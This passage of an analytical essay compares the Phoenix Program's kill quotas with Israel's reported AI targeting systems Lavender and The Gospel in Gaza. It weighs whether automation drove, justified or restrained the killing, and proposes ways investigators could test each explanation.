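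For 1969 the program set a goal of 1,800 a month. By the end of August it had reported 12,156, or 84 per cent of the goal for those eight months. The monthly average had risen from 1,107 to 1,520. The CIA's *Comments on the 6 October 1969 Paper Entitled 'The Phoenix Program'* defended the goals as an incentive and took the results as evidence that they worked, but the figures would also have risen if officials had started to count more doubtful cases. According to Citizendium's wiki article *Phoenix Program*, the quotas encouraged people to denounce others to settle grudges.

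US Army historian Villard (2021) writes that Phoenix neutralized some 80,000 people between 1968 and 1972, that about a third of them died, and that some were certainly not Viet Cong. RAND's *The Phoenix Program and Contemporary Counterinsurgency* concluded that the program helped the war effort but did substantial political harm, so it was of some use despite its quotas.

Production targets, a focus on junior men, a loose definition of the enemy and a habit of counting one's own successes can therefore arise without AI. But Phoenix depended on informers, prisoners and local files, which limited how fast it could find names. Lavender marked tens of thousands of people within weeks, most of them junior men whom Israel had not routinely tracked. Office procedure could not have supplied those names. Someone Phoenix listed by mistake might also survive arrest and eventually clear his name, while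 an air strike offers no such chance.

### Cause, excuse or restraint

Renic and Schwarz think systematic methods such as automation lead to more killing. They draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who argued in 1973 that people's moral inhibitions weaken when an authority approves the violence, when the work becomes routine and when they stop seeing the victims as human. Routine weakens inhibitions because people have fewer decisions to make, and so fewer occasions for moral questions to arise. Renic and Schwarz also quote Barack Obama's remark that the machinery of the American drone program "started becoming too easy".

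Their argument is about weapons that attack without human intervention, so it applies to Gaza only by extension. It does fit the case of the officer who added 1,200 names to the tracking system because attacks had slowed. That was easy to do with a long list and would not have been with a stack of hand-built files.

Experts who spoke to +972 Magazine thought the policy came first and the technology helped to justify it. The technology journalist Brian Merchant said that AI gives armies a rationale to assert "an agenda they already had". The dates support him, since the army raised the casualty threshold on 7 October 2023, about two weeks before the general approval of Lavender's lists. On 9 October, the army's spokesman, Daniel Hagari, said that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy".

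The early bombing did not depend on lists of people either. In the first five days, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets that Israel bombed were what the army calls "power targets", mostly high-rises and public buildings. Sources told +972 Magazine that such strikes were meant to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. One recalled that in earlier campaigns officers had asked staff to find high-rises with half a floor that they could attribute to Hamas. The air force said every one of these attacks had a legitimate military target. The Gospel may have proposed some of the buildings, but the army had also bombed power targets in 2014, before it set up its AI-based target centre.

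The army, however, publicly denied that it used AI to identify militants, so if Lavender served as a justification, it may have persuaded mainly people inside the army. Alon, an intelligence analyst who returned to his base after 7 October, told the London Review of Books that the simplest thing for commanders was to say, "we let the machines do it". He added that they wanted to bomb hundreds of targets a day.

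B. gave the strongest defence of automation when he said he trusted statistics more than a soldier who had just lost a friend. The roboticist Ron Arkin has made a similar case for autonomous weapons. Article 36's *War criminality* (2022) quotes and disputes Paul Scharre's summary of that case, which says such weapons would not seek revenge or become angry or scared. Evidence from civilian offices gives the idea some support. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them, and a computer won't refuse a student a grant because he came by car.

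But B. also said that officers lowered the suspicion cut-off when superiors shouted for more targets. The software may have scored everyone without emotion, but people under pressure decided how high a score made someone a target. D., another of Abraham's sources, thought the casualty policy itself "had an element of revenge". When discretion moves from the officer to whoever controls the settings, that person can choose them out of revenge.

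The three explanations could each be partly right, but they lead to different predictions.

| Role of automation | The army loses the software but keeps its orders | The army keeps the software but tightens its orders |
|---|---|---|
| Drives the killing | Far fewer strikes | Only slightly fewer strikes |
| Justifies the killing | Strikes continue on other grounds | Far fewer strikes |
| Restrains the killing | More strikes on the wrong people | Fewer strikes, similar share of errors |

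There is some evidence of how tighter orders affected strikes. B. found it "really difficult" to attack when the limit fell to five. Abraham's sources also said that by April 2024 the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets, partly because of American pressure. Both accounts count against the idea that the software drove the killing by itself. But tighter orders may not fully explain the change, because by then most homes in Gaza were damaged or destroyed and the displacement of the population had made the tracking programs less useful.

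Nobody has observed the opposite case, in which the army loses the software and keeps the orders. The army would have had few names of junior fighters to work from, but judging by the first five days, it would probably have kept bombing buildings heavily. The software may therefore have affected which people the army killed more than how intensely it bombed.

Investigators could learn more from the army's own records, but they would need the date of every change to the suspicion cut-off and every demand for more targets. If the cut-off usually fell just after such a demand, commanders were driving the software's output. If proposals rose whenever the list grew, even though nobody had asked for more, officers were striking because more targets were available.

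Investigators could test B.'s defence by comparing units that accepted Lavender's listings with units that relied on their own officers' judgement in the same weeks. Post-strike assessments are missing, but investigators could instead check each unit's targets against the army's later database of named fighters.
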